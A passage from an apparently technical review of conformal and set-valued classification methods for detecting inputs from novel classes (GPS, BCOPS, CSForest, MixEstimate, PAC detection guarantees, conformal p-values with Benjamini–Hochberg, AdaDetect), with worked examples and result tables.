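| Density-level | 3% | 3 of 4 | 25% | 3 of 4 |
| One-class support vector machine | 8% | 2 of 4 | 53% | 2 of 4 |
| Biased support vector machine | 63% | 3 of 4 | 88% | 4 of 4 |
| BCOPS with random forest | 47% | 2 of 4 | 68% | 4 of 4 |
| GPS | 65% | 2 of 4 | 98% | 1 of 4 |
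| GPS with feature selection | 72% | 0 of 4 | 96% | 0 of 4 |

GPS detected the most novel inputs, but it also missed more coverage targets than BCOPS did. With feature selection, coverage of the four known digits ranged from 97.0% to 98.6%, so for one digit GPS left out the correct label three times as often as allowed. The standard errors over 200 repetitions were below 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the shortfall. Lower coverage shrinks the regions and raises detection, so the gap between detection rates of 72% and 47% overstates GPS's advantage at equal coverage. The biased support vector machine deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it nearly matched plain GPS on the digits and only one class fell below its coverage target.

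Two details of the calibration may explain the shortfalls. First, the cutoff was the plain 1st percentile of the calibration scores, without the "+ 1" correction. Second, each method's settings were chosen on the same calibration data to give small prediction sets, which favours settings whose regions happen to look small and sufficient on those examples. Using a third portion of labelled data only to set the cutoff would avoid the second problem.

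Feature selection can help by giving each measurement a weight between 0 and 1 and penalising the sum of the weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative measurements to zero. In a simulation with two informative measurements and 98 of pure noise, it reduced the average prediction set for known inputs from 2.18 labels to 1.32 and raised the detection rate from 98% to 100%. BCOPS detected 26% and the density-level method 33%. Both versions of GPS again had about 98% coverage of one class instead of 99%.

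The published version of the method, *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes* (Wang and Qiao, 2023), emphasizes its use with many classes. In *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees*, Wang and Qiao (2024) replace the kernel with a neural network so that the method can handle large datasets. They prove that the expected set size reaches the smallest value the chosen family of networks can achieve while each class meets its coverage requirement. *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) extends the method to partial feedback, where the system does not observe the true label after each prediction and has to estimate it.

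### Avoiding the split

Splitting leaves half the data for training and half for calibration, and a different random split may change the result for a borderline input. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) add in *MMDCP* that the computation BCOPS needs grows with the square of the number of classes. This is true if the batch grows with the number of classes, since every class needs its own classifier and each classifier trains on half the batch.

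Their alternative scores an input by its distance from the average of class k, after dividing each measurement by its standard deviation in that class. It uses all the examples of the class both to compute the averages and to calibrate the score. This saves data, but the ranking argument no longer holds because the class average lies closer to the examples used to compute it than to a new input. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove exact coverage only for a version that uses the true averages and standard deviations. For the practical version, they prove that the p-values approach the exact ones as the amount of data grows.

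The error can be large in small samples. With 20 examples and 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, the squared distances average 95 for the calibration examples and about 117 for a new member of the class. Many new members would therefore look more unusual than every calibration example. The score also does not use the batch to identify which measurements distinguish a novel class. In Guan and Tibshirani's simulation, the ideal version of this score would rank inputs exactly as the density-level score does.

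*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2024) keeps the comparison with the test batch and avoids the split in another way. Its method, CSForest, grows many decision trees, each on random samples drawn with replacement from class k, the other known classes and the test batch, treating the batch as one more class. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the items it is drawn from. To compare a test input with an example of class k, CSForest uses only the trees grown without either of them, about one tree in seven, and checks which of the two gets more support for class k. Label k stays in the prediction set if the test input scores at least as high as enough of the class's examples.

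Every comparison uses a different group of trees, so there is no single ranking and the usual guarantee does not apply. Han and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α for each known class, or 90% at α = 0.05. The factor of two comes from treating the comparisons as a tournament in which the class k examples and a new member of class k all play one another, with no ties. Any m players win m(m − 1)/2 games among themselves, or (m − 1)/2 each on average. For any limit on wins, at most about twice as many players can therefore fall within it as in a single ranking. In most of the experiments, coverage was close to 95%.

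The next table gives the share of test inputs whose prediction set contained at least one wrong label, in tests with novel inputs at α = 0.05. Lower is better. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the novel class in the chest X-rays was viral lung disease.

| Data | CSForest | BCOPS | Conformal random forest without the batch | Density-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.1% | 23.7% | 33.8% | 89.0% |
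| Fashion-MNIST | 26.6% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 66.6% |
| Network connections | 0.01% | 0.06% | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.6% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 72.8% |

On MNIST, CSForest rejected about 90% of the unseen digits. On the chest X-rays, which were much harder, more than half of the sets contained a wrong label, and avoiding the split made almost no difference. Using data more efficiently cannot help much when the available measurements barely separate the classes.

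Using the batch can also make predictions worse when it contains no new classes. In one version of the MNIST test, Han and colleagues changed the proportions of the digits 0 to 5 and included no novel digits. BCOPS included a wrong label in 55.6% of its sets, compared with 42.8% for the forest that ignored the batch and 29.1% for CSForest. Unlike BCOPS, CSForest weights set size by f_test(x) + w·f(x), where f is the density of the training data and w is usually 1. The second term keeps some emphasis on separating the known classes, which may partly explain CSForest's better result.

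### Wrong labels in the training data

The methods above assume correct training labels. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested BCOPS with some labels replaced by random ones. They used two simulations and MNIST, with a random forest and a 95% coverage target. Coverage held up well, remaining stable until about 40% noise in the simulation with two known classes and almost never averaging below 95% on MNIST. Detection dropped sharply in all three experiments within the first 10% of noise, then partly recovered as noise increased.

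A calculation for MNIST suggests why. Suppose 10% of the labels are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 5, all ten digits are equally common in the batch, and the classifier is ideal. About 8.3% of the images labelled "3" then show other known digits. The ideal score v_k for the label "3" is 0.90 for real threes, 0.14 for other known digits and 0 for unseen digits. The region must keep 95% of the images labelled "3", so it must keep at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. This lowers the cutoff to about 0.14. An ideal classifier could still separate 0.14 from 0, but a real one makes errors larger than this gap, so the region also includes many unseen digits.

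At very high noise, the examples with any one label are nearly a random sample of all the known digits. Each classifier then learns to separate the known digits as a group from the batch, so it can again reject unseen ones. The sets for known digits contain almost every label, which fits Barreto de Farias and de Castro's suspicion that BCOPS kept its coverage by including most or all of the classes. With BCOPS, good coverage on labelled data can hide poor detection of new classes, so checking a sample of training labels by hand is worthwhile.

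### When a known class changes its appearance

Per-class coverage requires exchangeability within each class, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. New lighting at the door, a replacement scanner or a change in how nurses take a measurement can violate this condition even when no new class appears.

Methods that learn from the batch can be more sensitive to such changes than others. Suppose the only known class follows N(0,1) in training, and a new instrument adds 1 to every measurement in the batch. A density-level set keeps its limits at −1.96 and 1.96 and rejects 17% of the shifted inputs. BCOPS learns that batch inputs tend to be higher, so it puts its whole 5% allowance for false rejections on the high side and rejects 26%. It looks for any difference between the batch and the training examples, so it can respond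 to a change of instrument as it would to a new class.

In Guan and Tibshirani's simulation, the novel class was identical to class 1 except for a shift of three standard deviations in one measurement, and BCOPS rejected 84% of the novel inputs. If the same inputs had been members of class 1 recorded with a faulty sensor, BCOPS would have rejected the same 84%, and every rejection would have been a false alarm. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can tell from them whether the inputs come from a new class or a faulty sensor.

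Guan and Tibshirani suggest allowing for simple changes, such as multiplying every measurement by one constant and adding another, but leave this to future work. Han and colleagues likewise propose assuming that any change within a class is small. Until such methods exist, the practical remedy is to label a few inputs from the new setting. If many of the rejected inputs belong to known classes, those classes have changed and the method needs new calibration data.

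### Small batches and rare new classes

Detection depends on the number of novel inputs in the batch, because the classifier has to learn from them. If 0.1% of a batch of 10,000 is novel, each of the two halves into which BCOPS splits the batch contains about five novel inputs. A random forest is unlikely to draw a boundary around five inputs scattered over many dimensions, even if a perfect estimate of f_test would reveal the new class.

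Han and colleagues tested an extreme case on MNIST, with 200 training images for each of the digits 0 to 5 and a test batch of only five images of each of the ten digits. CSForest detected about 40% of the unseen digits and gave the rest a known label. It also included a wrong label for about 42% of the known digits. The density-level method made such errors on about 95% of inputs. Twenty novel images in a batch of 50 were therefore enough to help, but that is 40% of the batch, a much larger share than most users would expect.

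Rarity causes a second problem that a larger batch cannot fix. With one known class, the best region is the same for every positive novel share, because changing the share does not change how the ratio f_k/f_test ranks inputs. When there are several known classes, however, the allowance goes mainly toward excluding whichever other inputs are most common, as shown earlier. Before relying on a method, an operator can measure both effects by withholding one known class, adding 5, 20 and then 100 of its members to a batch, and counting how many the method rejects.

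When a decision about a single new input cannot wait for a batch, Guan and Tibshirani suggest weighting by the training density f but never letting the weight fall below a floor c, so that μ(x) is the larger of f(x) and c. This ranks inputs near the training data as class probabilities do, and ranks those far away by density. With equally common classes at 0 and 4, α = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the region for the class at 0 runs from about −3.3 to 1.65, and the region for the class at 4 runs from about 2.35 to 7.3. Inputs at −10 and at 20 both receive empty sets, and less than 0.1% of each class lies beyond its outer boundary. However, the user has to choose c and estimate where the training density falls below it, which is hard when each input has many measurements.

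## Estimating how many inputs are novel and how many are missed

How far a user can trust a classifier's output depends on the novel share π as well as on the classifier's false alarm and detection rates. Take the earlier example of a known class and a novel class two standard deviations apart, where a miss level of α = 0.05 allows 64% detection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel. The classifier labels 855 of the 900 known inputs and 36 of the novel ones, so 4.0% of the 891 labelled inputs are novel. It rejects 109 inputs, and 64 of them are novel. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs are novel, just 0.4% of the labelled inputs are novel. But only about 11% of the rejected inputs are novel, so a person checking them by hand goes through about nine to find one that is.

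Guan and Tibshirani define the false labelling rate as the expected share of novel inputs among those that receive at least one known label. Known inputs that receive a wrong label don't count as errors in this rate. In the example, when a tenth of the inputs are novel, the rate falls from 6.6% at α = 0.01 to 2.8% at α = 0.10.

### Working back from the number of empty sets

A user with an unlabelled batch can count the empty prediction sets but can't see which of them belong to novel inputs. Guan and Tibshirani estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it. Let N be the number of inputs in the batch and N_∅ the number with empty sets. Let w_k be the estimated share of known class k in the batch, and r_k the share of held-out examples of class k that receive an empty set. Then

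detection rate ≈ (N_∅ − N Σ w_k r_k) / (N(1 − Σ w_k)),

false labelling rate ≈ (N − N_∅ − N Σ w_k(1 − r_k)) / (N − N_∅).

In the example with 109 empty sets, a known share of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 5% imply 45 false alarms. The other 64 empty sets come from the 100 novel inputs, which gives the correct detection rate of 64%.

Small errors in the estimated known share greatly change the estimated detection and false labelling rates. If the true share is 0.90, an estimate of 0.92 gives a detection rate of 79% and a false labelling rate of 1.9%, while an estimate of 0.88 gives 54% and 6.2%. The problem is worse when novel inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel and the user estimates 0.5%, the formula gives an impossible detection rate of 123%.

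Guan and Tibshirani suggest using these estimates to choose α, for example as the smallest value that keeps the false labelling rate below 10%. For the network connections, they chose α to target an estimated detection rate of 95%, slightly below the 97.3% that BCOPS achieved. On the handwritten digits, the estimated curves also followed the actual ones reasonably well.

### Estimating class shares without labels

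Both formulas need the shares w_k, which the batch does not show directly. (The Good–Turing estimate can use labelled data alone, but only when classes are missing because they are rare.) Guan and Tibshirani look for regions that novel inputs avoid. If S_l is such a region, only known classes contribute to the share of the batch inside it:

P_test(S_l) = Σ_k w_k P_k(S_l).

The batch gives an estimate of the left-hand side, and the labelled examples give an estimate of each P_k(S_l). One region per known class provides as many equations as unknown shares. The procedure, MixEstimate, works as follows:

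1. Split the labelled data and the batch into halves and train a classifier for each class l, as in BCOPS.
2. Use the classifier from the first half to estimate log(f_l(x)/f_test(x)).
3. Compute this value for the examples of class l in the second half. Find the values where these examples are most concentrated, leaving out a share ζ of them (0.2 by default). The inputs with these values form S_l.
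4. Count how much of each known class and of the batch in the second half falls in each region, and solve for the shares by least squares.
5. Swap the halves, repeat and average the results. The novel share is whatever remains after adding up the known shares.

Suppose S_1 contains 80% of class 1 and 2% of class 2, while S_2 contains 5% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. If the regions contain 48.6% and 27% of the batch, the equations give shares of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2, which leaves 0.1 for novel inputs.

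The equations count any novel inputs that fall in the regions as members of known classes. In this example, if a fifth of the novel inputs fall in S_1, the estimated novel share drops from 10% to 7.7%. A larger ζ shrinks the regions to the most typical members of each class, where novel inputs are less likely to fall, but it also leaves fewer examples to count.

### When the novel share is identifiable

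Even unlimited data do not determine π without an assumption about the novel class. Suppose 10% of the people at the door are strangers who look different from the enrolled population. The photographs would be the same if 30% were strangers and two-thirds of those strangers looked exactly like the enrolled population. Blanchard and colleagues therefore take π to be the smallest novel share consistent with the difference between the batch and the known data.

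This smallest share equals the true one if the novel distribution cannot be written as a mixture that gives the known distribution a positive weight. When both have densities, this means the ratio e(x)/f(x) must come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere.

The condition can hold even when the known and novel classes overlap heavily. If the known class is N(0,1) and the novel class is N(2,1), the ratio of novel to known density is exp(2x − 2), which approaches zero as x decreases, so π is identifiable. If the novel class is instead centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is lowest at 0, where it equals one half, so half of the novel distribution is indistinguishable from a copy of the known one. In that case, if 10% of inputs are novel, even a perfect estimate of the smallest novel share consistent with the data gives only 5%.

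When there are several known classes, they must also be distinguishable from one another in the data. Guan and Tibshirani prove that MixEstimate converges to the true shares if novel inputs have zero probability of falling in any of the regions, the equations have a unique solution, and the densities are well behaved. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the class shares, including that of the novel class, when the distribution within each known class stays fixed.

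### A lower bound from novelty scores

A lower bound on π requires no assumption about the novel class. Let the score be larger for more unusual inputs, and let F_known(u), F_nov(u) and F_mix(u) be the shares of known, novel and batch inputs with scores of at most u. If the known inputs in the batch have the same score distribution as the labelled ones, then

F_mix(u) = (1 − π)F_known(u) + πF_nov(u) ≥ (1 − π)F_known(u),

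and therefore

π ≥ 1 − F_mix(u)/F_known(u).

For example, if 95% of known inputs but only 86% of batch inputs score at most u, at least about 9.5% of the batch is novel.

This bound ignores sampling error. With 2,000 points in each sample, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error across a whole estimated distribution, puts both curves within 0.033 of their true values with 95% confidence. Allowing for this error lowers the bound to 1 − 0.893/0.917, or about 0.026. Most of the reduction comes from allowing the user to choose u after seeing the data. If the user fixes u in advance, a normal approximation gives about 0.079.

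Blanchard and colleagues prove the same bound for any classifier that accepts some inputs as known. Their version replaces F_mix(u) with the share of the batch that the classifier accepts, and F_known(u) with the share of the known data that it accepts. The best choice of classifier or cutoff depends on the amount of data. The table shows the bounds for N(0,1) and N(2,1) when the true novel share is 10%.

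| Cutoff u | Known inputs at or below u | Bound with unlimited data | 95% bound with 20,000 points per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 84% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| −1 | 16% | 9.9% | None above zero |

A cutoff far to the left excludes nearly all novel inputs, but it also leaves few known inputs to count. The usual 5% false alarm cutoff is therefore a poor choice for estimating the share of novel inputs.

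A positive lower bound is also evidence that the batch contains novel inputs. But detecting a small share of them takes a lot of data. If 1% of inputs are novel and 95% of the novel ones score above the 5% false alarm cutoff, the 95% lower bound at that cutoff becomes positive only with about 108,000 points in each sample.

Ngnie prints a different bound:

π ≥ (F_mix(u) − F_known(u)) / (1 − F_known(u)).

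The inequality is correct but useless when novel inputs have larger scores, as they do in his method. F_mix(u) is then no greater than F_known(u), so the bound is never above zero. With the figures 0.95 and 0.86, it is −1.8. In his simulations, known scores follow a Beta(2,5) distribution (mean 0.29) and novel scores follow Beta(4,3) or Beta(6,2) (means 0.57 and 0.75), so the printed bound cannot be positive there except by sampling error. He reports that his bounds are valid more than 95% of the time, but a bound of zero or less is always valid. Replacing the shares at or below u with the shares above u turns his formula into 1 − F_mix(u)/F_known(u), so he appears to have reversed the direction of the comparison with u.

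Ngnie also gives a version for inputs that arrive one at a time. An operator can check it after every input without losing the confidence guarantee, but it needs the same correction. With the simplest of his formulas, 2,000 calibration points, and shares of 0.95 and 0.86, the corrected 95% bound becomes positive after about 3,300 inputs.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no useful upper confidence bound on π can hold in general, except when the number of possible inputs is finite. A novel class can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the known data, so a finite sample can never rule out that one is present. They also show that no estimator of π is guaranteed to reach a particular accuracy at a given sample size across all distributions.

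### When the proportions of known classes change

The lower bound can be wrong if the proportions of the known classes differ between the batch and the labelled data. Suppose 98% of class A but only 86% of class B score at most u, and the labelled data contain three times as many examples of A as of B. Then F_known(u) = 0.95. If the batch is entirely class B, F_mix(u) = 0.86 and the formula again gives 9.5%, although nothing in the batch is novel. A shift towards class A can hide novel inputs. If 97% of the batch is class A and 3% is novel, and only 5% of the novel inputs score at most u, then F_mix(u) is 0.952 and the bound falls below zero.

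Per-class calibration avoids this problem. Each known class receives a non-empty set with probability at least 1 − α, whatever its share of the batch, so

π ≥ 1 − (share of the batch with at least one label)/(1 − α).

In the opening example, 891 of 1,000 inputs receive a label, which gives a lower bound of 6.2%. This bound does not account for sampling error in the batch and calibration sets.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* introduces PULSE, which first estimates the proportions of the known classes in the batch and reweights the labelled data to match. This leaves a positive-unlabelled problem, with the reweighted known data as the labelled class. PULSE then alternates between estimating the novel share, π, and training a classifier to separate known inputs from novel ones. It estimates π directly because subtracting the known shares from one would add up their errors. With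 100 known classes, underestimating each share by 0.001 would make the estimate of π ten percentage points too high.

### Guaranteeing the detection rate

Conformal methods fix the false alarm rate, and their detection rate depends on the data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) instead fixes the detection rate and lets the false alarm rate depend on the data. The method is intended for uses such as a survey of freshwater insects, where a scientist inspects every alarm and wants to miss as few new species as possible.

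If π is known, the mixture equation gives the score distribution of the novel inputs without any labelled examples of them:

F_nov(u) = [F_mix(u) − (1 − π)F_known(u)] / π.

The algorithm estimates F_mix from the batch and F_known from the labelled data. It then chooses the largest cutoff at which the estimate of F_nov is at most q, the share of novel inputs that the user is willing to miss. Rejecting every input above this cutoff detects about 1 − q of the novel inputs even if the score is bad, but a bad score also rejects many known inputs. If scores follow N(0,1) for known inputs and N(2,1) for novel ones, detecting 95% of novel inputs means rejecting 36% of known ones.

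The guarantee allows for an additional error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method detects at least 1 − q − ε of novel inputs if each sample contains more than

n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

points. The formula for F_nov divides by π, which magnifies the sampling errors in the other two curves. To guarantee 90% detection with 95% confidence, using q = ε = 0.05, each sample needs about 7,900 points if half the batch is novel, 315,000 if a tenth is novel, and 35 million if 1% is novel.

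These requirements are much stricter than the method usually needs. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated data with nine measurements per input, scoring inputs with an Isolation Forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate an input from the rest. They aimed to detect 98% of novel inputs. When 10% of inputs were novel, average detection was 90.7% with 100 points in each sample and 97.5% with 10,000. When 1% were novel, the corresponding averages were 71.0% and 93.2%. False alarms were less predictable. With 10% novel inputs and 10,000 points, the false alarm rate averaged 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal cutoff.

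On real data, the false alarm rate at a detection target of 95% varied widely. An extended version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), reports rates between 0.06% and 85% on six standard datasets. At the upper end, a user who insists on 95% detection has to inspect most of the known inputs.

The guarantee still holds if the user enters too high a value for π, provided that batch scores tend to be at least as large as known scores. But even a small overstatement can cause many more known inputs to be flagged as novel. The next table shows this effect for the N(0,1) and N(2,1) example when 10% of inputs are novel, the target is 95% detection, and sampling error is negligible.

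| Value entered for π | Novel inputs detected | Known inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 87% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.11 | 99% | 58% |

The experiments show the same sensitivity. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by up to one percentage point on the six datasets, detection rose by at most 4.7 points, while false alarms rose by as much as 24.6 points.

A detection guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on π, but unlabelled data can provide only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators of π as a practical substitute. On simulated data, the estimates from all but one, SPY, moved toward the true value as the samples grew. SPY also consistently overestimated π on the real datasets, causing many false alarms. Two estimators that find the lowest value of F_mix/F_known along a classifier's curve tended to underestimate π, which risks missing novel inputs. Liu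 and colleagues recommend comparing three estimates, but none of the estimators guarantees an upper bound.

An upper bound on π can come from expert knowledge or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, from inspecting a sample of the inputs. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen inputs and finds 30 novel ones, the 95% upper bound is about 13%. If the expert finds none, the bound is about 1%. Another option is to collect the batch where novel inputs are more common, because the cutoff remains valid when π changes later. This works only if the score distributions of the known and novel inputs stay the same. The guarantee does not cover a new class that appears after the batch was collected, or an adversary who chooses inputs to avoid detection.

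## Testing for outliers with a limit on false alarms

Someone who checks every rejected input by hand needs to know what share of them will come from known classes. Even at a fixed false alarm rate, this share rises as novel inputs become rarer. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) controls the share directly by testing a whole batch of inputs together.

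### One reference sample for all known classes

The method ignores class labels. It pools the known data into one reference sample with distribution P and checks whether each test input also came from P. Bates and colleagues call an input an outlier if it did not come from P.

1. Split the reference sample in two and train a detector, such as a one-class support vector machine, on one part.
2. Use the detector to score the n examples in the other part, which form the calibration set, and the m test inputs.
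3. Turn each test score into a conformal p-value, which is low if few calibration examples look as unusual.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the m p-values and flag the inputs that it selects.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of known inputs among the flagged ones,

FDR = E[known inputs flagged / max(1, all inputs flagged)],

so a batch with no flagged inputs counts as zero. (The false labelling rate concerns the other inputs, those that receive a label.) The user chooses a target β for the false discovery rate. Most papers call this target α, which here stands for the miss level.

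The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most βk/m, and flags the first k inputs. With ten inputs and β = 0.2, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.075, and the others exceed 0.3. The procedure flags the first four inputs, even though the third p-value is above its limit of 0.06, because the fourth is below its limit of 0.08.

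The limits are set this way because at most a share t of known inputs should have p-values of t or less. A threshold of βk/m should therefore flag at most about βk known inputs. If the procedure flags k inputs in total, at most about a share β of them are known.

This makes the procedure much stricter than one with a fixed false alarm rate when novel inputs are hard to detect. The table again uses the distributions N(0,1) and N(2,1), with the measurement as the score and very large samples.

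| Novel share | Rule | Flagged per 1,000 inputs | Known inputs among the flagged | Novel inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% false alarm rate | 109 | 41% | 64% |
| 10% | FDR target of 10% | 22 | 9% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% false alarm rate | 56 | 89% | 64% |
| 1% | FDR target of 10% | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |

When a tenth of inputs are novel, the FDR rule flags only inputs with p-values below about 0.002. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that at such low thresholds, detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novel inputs they find.

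### P-values that share a calibration set

The standard proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent. If the calibration set happens to contain few unusual examples, every test input looks more unusual and all the p-values tend to be low. Bates and colleagues prove that with n calibration examples, the correlation between the p-values of any two known inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2), or about 0.005 when n is 200.

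Even such a small correlation can invalidate a method that combines evidence from many inputs. Fisher's combination test sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that if this test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the actual rate approaches 20.5% in large samples. As the batch grows further relative to the calibration set, the rate approaches 50%.

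The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because the p-values are positively dependent in a strong sense. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which starts by adding one known test input to the calibration set. Its rank among these n + 1 examples is equally likely to take any value, wherever the other test inputs fall relative to the enlarged set. With those positions fixed, raising the known input's p-value either leaves each of the other p-values unchanged or raises it by 1/(n + 1).

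This helps because a false alarm matters less when the procedure flags many inputs. When a known input gets a low p-value by chance, the other p-values are likely to be low too, so the false alarm tends to be one of many flags. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most β(1 − π), where π is the novel share of the batch. This bound holds however poor the detector is, though a poor detector flags very little.

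If a third of the inputs are novel, a 10% target keeps the false discovery rate to at most 6.7%. Storey's correction allows for this by estimating the share of inputs that come from known classes and raising the level at which the procedure runs. It bases the estimate on the large p-values, which mostly belong to known inputs. For example, if 360 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimated share is 361/500, or 72%, and the procedure can run at 10%/0.72, or about 13.9%. The correction can fail for positively dependent p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the false discovery rate below the target for conformal p-values.

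### A guarantee for one particular calibration set

These results hold on average over calibration sets, as coverage guarantees do. The false alarm rate varies most between sets, relative to its average, at the low thresholds that matter here. With 1,600 calibration examples, a threshold of 0.01 gives an average false alarm rate of 1%, but about 3% of calibration sets give a rate above 1.5%. A company that uses one expensive reference sample for years will have that sample's false alarm rate the whole time, even if it is well above the average.

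Bates and colleagues therefore raise the p-values slightly to make them calibration-conditional. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chance that a known input receives an adjusted p-value of t or less is then at most t, for every t at once. When scores have no ties, the actual false alarm rates at thresholds 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on behave like n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. The method finds limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most b_i for every i. It then replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with b_i.

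With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises 0.025 to 0.038. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would raise the smallest p-value to 0.040 according to the paper's formula, although its text says more than 0.1. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different test inputs are also independent, so Fisher's test becomes safe to use.

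Bates and colleagues measured the downside on seven standard datasets. They scored inputs with an Isolation Forest, calibrated on between about 1,100 and 2,000 examples, and made a tenth of each test batch outliers. The target false discovery rate was 20%, with Storey's correction and δ = 0.1. The 90th percentiles in the table show the false discovery rate for an unlucky draw of training and calibration data, one that gave a higher rate than nine in ten other draws.

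| Data | 90th percentile of FDR, standard | 90th percentile of FDR, adjusted | Outliers detected, standard | Outliers detected, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Network connections | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
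| Forest cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI (images of objects) | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average false discovery rate with standard p-values was at or below the target on every dataset except the digits, where it was 20.2%. The adjustment removes few detections when the detector separates outliers well. On the digits, it removes more than three-quarters of them and lowers an unlucky user's false discovery rate from 27% to 17%. The choice of p-values hardly matters on the last two datasets, because the detector finds almost nothing.

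Testing inputs in groups can recover some of this loss. Bates and colleagues combined p-values in groups of ten and aimed for a false discovery rate of 10% among flagged groups. Half the inputs in each affected group were outliers. On the mammography data, they detected 60% of the affected groups with the standard p-values and 33% with the adjusted ones. Group testing suits inputs that arrive together from one source, such as several photographs of the same visitor, but it does not identify the individual outliers.

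### How many inputs the procedure must flag at once

A conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), and the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for small k may be lower than that. Hennhöfer and Preisach give the smallest number of inputs that the procedure can flag, if it flags any:

k_min = ⌈m / (β(n + 1))⌉.

With 200 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.00498. With 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target, the limit for the kth smallest p-value is 0.1k/1,000, which first exceeds 0.00498 at k = 50, where it is 0.005. The procedure therefore flags either at least 50 inputs or none.

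Suppose the batch contains 30 novel inputs and the detector scores all of them above every known input. The procedure can flag them only if at least 20 known inputs also score above the whole calibration set, which happens about 2% of the time, so even a perfect detector would almost always report nothing. With 50 novel inputs, it would find all of them every time. In a similar example from Hennhöfer and Preisach, with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, a perfect detector finds an average of 3.1% of the novel inputs if there are five and 100% if there are ten.

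Calibration-conditional p-values further raise the minimum number of inputs the procedure must flag if it flags any. With 200 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the smallest adjusted p-value is about 0.023, so the procedure would have to flag either none of the 1,000 inputs or at least 228.

More calibration data solve the problem, but flagging a single input among 1,000 at a 10% target takes 9,999 examples. Smaller batches need fewer examples, and 200 are enough to flag a single input in a batch of 20. But the guarantee then applies to each batch separately. Suppose 1,000 inputs are split into 50 batches, five of which contain one novel input each, and the detector finds all five. Each of the other 45 batches has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, so together they add at least 4.5 known inputs to the flagged set on average. Nearly half of the flagged inputs could then be known, even though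 every batch meets its 10% target.

A user can check k_min before collecting any test data. If k_min exceeds the number of novel inputs that could plausibly be in the batch, a better detector will not help. A low enough k_min does not guarantee good detection, though. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's experiments, detection was sometimes weak even with enough calibration data.

### Training the detector on the test batch

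The detectors of Bates and colleagues learn only from reference data, so they have to guess what novel inputs look like. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, let the detector learn from the test batch and still control the false discovery rate. Their method, AdaDetect, works as follows:

1. Split the reference sample into a training part and a calibration part.
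2. Mix the calibration examples with the test inputs, without marking which is which.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from this mixture, and use the estimated probability of belonging to the mixture as the score.
4. Compute p-values for the test inputs from the calibration scores and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Novel inputs occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. Even if the classifier overfits, it treats calibration examples and known test inputs alike, so their scores remain exchangeable. BCOPS has to split the test batch to keep memorisation from biasing the comparison, whereas AdaDetect lets the classifier memorise the calibration examples too. The drawback is that the calibration examples dilute the novel inputs. If the calibration part is as large as the test batch, the proportion of novel inputs in the mixture is half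 that in the batch.

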